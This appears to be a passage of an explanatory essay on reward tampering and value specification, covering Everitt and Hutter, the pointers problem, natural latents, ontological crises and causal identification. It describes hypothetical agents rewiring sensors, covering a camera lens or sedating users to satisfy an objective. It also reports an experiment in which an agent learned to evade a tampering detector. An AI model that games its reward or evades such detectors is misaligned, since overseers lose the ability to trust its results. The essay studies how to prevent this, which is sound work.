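The right-hand formula does not contain the reward, so the second agent gains nothing from a false one. But somebody has to write $u$, which is hard for a vague goal like making people happy, and harder if the agent is a neural network and nobody knows how it represents the state.

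Everitt and Hutter's compromise lets the agent learn $u$ from the reward signal but restricts its actions. The agent's current beliefs about $u$ imply how probable each reward would be in a given state if the signal were accurate. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that could result, these probabilities match the ones it actually assigns to the rewards. Suppose a chess agent can receive −1, 0 or 1 and has no idea which positions win. It should expect an accurate signal to give a 1 with probability 1/3. If it rewired its sensor, it would expect a 1 with certainty, so the rule forbids the rewiring. The designers don't have to list which actions count as tampering, but they must give the agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever the signal is accurate. Otherwise the rule would also forbid legitimate actions. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to construct such beliefs reliably.

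Designers could also teach the goal with examples. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a scheme in which the agent builds a model of the world purely by learning to predict, and a separate classifier learns from labelled examples which states of the model count as building a bridge. If the agent then thinks of a new way to fool its camera, the classifier can reject the plan because the model contains no bridge. When the model changes, designers can retrain the classifier on the old examples.

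A system trained on labelled examples of bridge-building might learn the concept "situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building when they trained this system" instead of the concept of a bridge. This concept fits the labels at least as well, because it also fits the mistakes in them. More examples cannot rule it out, because people have labelled those too. But it is more complicated than the concept of a bridge, so a learner that prefers simple concepts might still choose the latter if the labels contain few mistakes.

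The post suggests asking people about imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world with nobody to label it. People would say it is a bridge, but under the rival concept it isn't. But to ask such questions, the system would have to describe states of its model in terms people understand.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

Even a learner that avoided the rival concept would need something in its model that matched what people had in mind. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that such a thing may not exist. An AI could try to learn what a person wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. If one of those worlds had a genocide in a country that the news ignores, the person might not notice it and might rank that world as high as a peaceful one. The AI would then learn that people object to genocide only when it is reported.

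The obvious correction is to aim for what the person cares about instead of what they can see. But it is unclear how to do this when the person cares about something that doesn't exist. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, even though there are no ghosts.

Wentworth argues that people's values depend on *latent variables*, things in a person's model of the world that the person infers rather than observes directly, such as trees, friends and ghosts. These values are not about sense data, since someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if they will never find out. Nor are they about complete physical states, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The *pointers problem* is to find out what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to the variables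 in a person's model.

An AI system that adopts the person's model will make the person's mistakes, but a better model may lack the terms in which the person's values make sense. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid this problem, because they have to predict the consequences with their own models. Wentworth points out that genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern person's model at all.

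Language models use words like "apricot" and "happiness" much as people do, which suggests that they have variables close to ours. But designers still have to find those variables and connect them to the objective, and training on people's ratings of answers does not do that.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's variable must have a counterpart in another's model. Two agents make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable accounts for the whole connection between the observations. The first agent's variable $\Lambda$ is then certain to be a function of the second's, whatever the second agent uses, exactly when

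$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The left-hand condition means that the two observations are independent once $\Lambda$ is known. The right-hand condition means that either observation alone determines $\Lambda$. The guarantee needs the right-hand condition because the second agent could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its hidden variable, so $\Lambda$ has to be a function of each. For example, in a gas at equilibrium, either of two distant regions reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one region carry no information about the other. An approximate version of the result covers cases that meet the conditions only roughly.

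The theorem gives some reason to expect that concepts like temperature will translate, but it doesn't establish whether these are the concepts people value. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are pictures of the plate from two cameras. A good wax apricot looks right in both, so neither picture shows whether the fruit is real, and "real apricot" fails the right-hand condition, which "looks like an apricot" comes much closer to meeting. To tell real fruit from wax, the agents would need other observations, such as the object's taste or its appearance after a month.

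### Goals that lose their terms

An agent's goal can also stop making sense when its model of the world improves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that keeps a region at a certain temperature. The agent starts with a classical model of physics, and its goal is defined in terms of the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so its utility function has nothing to apply to. A goal about sensor readings would still apply, because the possible readings stay the same. But designers want the temperature itself to be right, and an agent with a goal about readings might manipulate the sensors.

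In his proposal, the agent translates its goal through a map $\phi$ from states of the new model to probabilities over states of the old one:

$$U_{\text{new}} = U_{\text{old}} \circ \phi.$$

The agent chooses $\phi$ and a map in the other direction so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. The agent should be able to translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, translate that result back, and get nearly the same result as the new model. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

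He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The top row of the table shows the translated goal. The bottom row shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing in the second position from the left.

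| Goal in the four-position model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

The first goal translates as most people would expect, but it is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the end of the corridor. The inner positions all look alike, and the method splits the new middle one almost equally between the two old ones. That split may be reasonable, but the method derives it from the structure of the corridor, without considering why anyone would want the agent in the second position. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. The map in the table is the best of ten runs, because the search often settled on worse ones.

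### A robot that revises its idea of blue

Perhaps more often, a better model splits one term into several. Suppose that the blue-minimizing robot is a surgical device, that doctors have dyed a patient's cancer cells blue, and that the robot earns reward for destroying blue things. At first its model contains only patches of colour. As the model improves, the robot can distinguish cells from loose dye and cancer cells from healthy ones. It also finds that these categories don't exactly match what is blue, since some healthy cells have taken up the dye and some cancer cells have not. "Destroy what is blue" could now mean at least three things.

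| Object | Goal: blue things | Goal: dyed cells | Goal: cancer cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyed cancer cell | Shoot | Shoot | Shoot |
| Loose blue dye | Shoot | Leave | Leave |
| Dyed healthy cell | Shoot | Shoot | Leave |
| Undyed cancer cell | Leave | Leave | Shoot |

If nearly all of the robot's past reward came from dyed cancer cells, its experience is little evidence of which column is right. A cautious robot would shoot only dyed cancer cells, on which all three columns agree, and ask its programmers about the rest. One well-chosen question is enough here. If the programmers say the robot should leave a dyed healthy cell alone, only the last column remains, whereas a question about loose dye would leave two. The robot would have to repeat this whenever its model improved, for instance when it learned that some tumours are harmless and that treating others would do the patient more harm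 than good.

The answers become less useful as the robot becomes more capable. It may notice that its programmers make systematic mistakes, and it could then estimate what they would say without them. Later it may be able to predict and influence their answers. It would then learn nothing new from them, and its safest course would be to stay cautious about any goal it had not already settled.

The robot also needs protection against a fourth column, "whatever my camera registers as blue", which it could satisfy by covering the lens. Its designers might have it discount any goal it can satisfy completely and immediately, but that rule could also count against the right goal. If a laboratory found a marker that identified every cancer cell, the robot would have an easy and perfect solution and should use it.

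### Finding the cause or learning not to tamper

The robot works out its goal from whatever causes the colour. Arbital calls the general version of this approach *causal identification*. A successful method would have to identify the apricot as a hidden cause of the agent's sense data while the agent was passive and not interfering with its signals. The agent would then have to keep pursuing apricots after it gained new actions. As a starting point, Yudkowsky suggests assuming that the environment is a Bayesian network, a graph of causes and effects with probabilities attached, because statisticians already have methods for studying hidden causes in such networks.

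The alternative, training the agent not to tamper, may leave it indifferent to tampering by others. If a prankster leaves a wax apricot on the plate, such an agent can accept the reward without having tampered, whereas an agent that wants an apricot there will replace the wax one with a real one. This is a strong argument for causal identification, at least as a goal for designers.

But the apricot is only one of several causes of the reward. The light, the camera image and the observer's judgement are others, and the judgement is closer to the reward. Suppose that the agent's model is good enough to show when the observer looked away, and that the observer missed a real apricot once in 100 trials. The hypothesis that the reward follows the judgement gives the data a probability of 1. The hypothesis that it follows the apricot, with a 1% rate of error, gives

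$$0.99^{99} \times 0.01 \approx 0.0037,$$

so the evidence favours the judgement by about 270 to 1. More data of the same kind would increase the ratio. This is the labelled-bridge problem again. To get the agent to the apricot, designers have to exclude some variables from being the goal, or tell the agent in advance that the observer's mistakes are mistakes.

Yudkowsky thought that tamper avoidance was closer to something people could try with existing software, but called it an ad hoc approach to a deep problem. Later experiments support both points, since researchers could train agents against a tampering detector, but the agent in the simulation with movable blocks learned to evade it. Arbital lists what causal identification would have to achieve but gives no method for doing so. The two approaches may work best together, because an agent that leaves its signals alone for a while gives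 designers untampered data from which to identify the cause.

### Goals about perceivers

So far the right world state has been something outside the observer, but some goals also depend on the observer's own state. Suppose a person asks an AI system to make them comfortable. Designers could translate this as "keep the room at 21 °C", which specifies only the state of the air, but a person with a fever may shiver at that temperature. Comfort is partly a state of the person, so a correct state-based objective has to include the person's state.

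The system could then heat the room, hand the person a jumper, or give them a sedative that dulls the sense of cold. Each of these would make the person comfortable, so a later report of comfort would be true. Most people would object to the sedative unless they had asked for it.

Let $f(w,p)$ be the comfort of a person in condition $p$ in surroundings $w$. If the objective holds $p$ at its current value, the system gains nothing by sedating the person, but it also ignores a later fever. If $p$ can vary freely, the system responds to the fever but is also rewarded for sedation. The designers therefore need a rule about which changes to $p$ count. One possible rule is that the system responds to changes it did not cause and gains nothing from those it did. Even that rule needs an exception for someone who wants a painkiller, because that person wants the system to change their condition.

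Holding the perceiver fixed is even harder when the objective is a clear explanation, because an explanation has to change the listener's beliefs to succeed. Designers could let the agent change what the listener knows but not how the listener reasons and judges evidence, though the boundary is not sharp, since learning statistics changes both. They would also have to choose between aiming for a listener who feels that they understand and one who can answer new questions about the subject. The feeling is a real state of the listener, but it is the wrong target because an agent could produce it with a smooth but empty explanation.

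### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they wanted while their body floated in a tank. He argued that people have good reasons to refuse to plug in, including that they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. Everitt and Hutter write in a footnote to their 2016 paper that an agent that maximises reward would enter the machine and one that maximises utility would not, because the machine offers pleasant delusions but makes its user useless to the real world.

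That is true of a chess agent whose utility function refers to the board, but a utility function over world states can also refer to experiences. An agent with the objective "the users have pleasant experiences" would have a strong reason to put its users in the machine, though no reason to enter it itself. The users really would be having pleasant experiences, and the agent's measurements of them could be accurate. If the users would have refused, the designers specified the wrong state, as happened with the robot arm and the Lego block, even though the agent did not fake success.

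Experiences do sometimes belong in an objective. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues list virtual reality among the ways in which people already fool their own reward functions, but someone who puts on a headset for an hour usually knows what is happening. Hibbard similarly says that watching a film changes his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one. If a user asks for an hour's entertainment, the objective may only need to mention the experience. But when a user asks to talk to their daughter, the objective has to include the daughter herself, because a perfect simulation of her voice would give the user the same experience without her.
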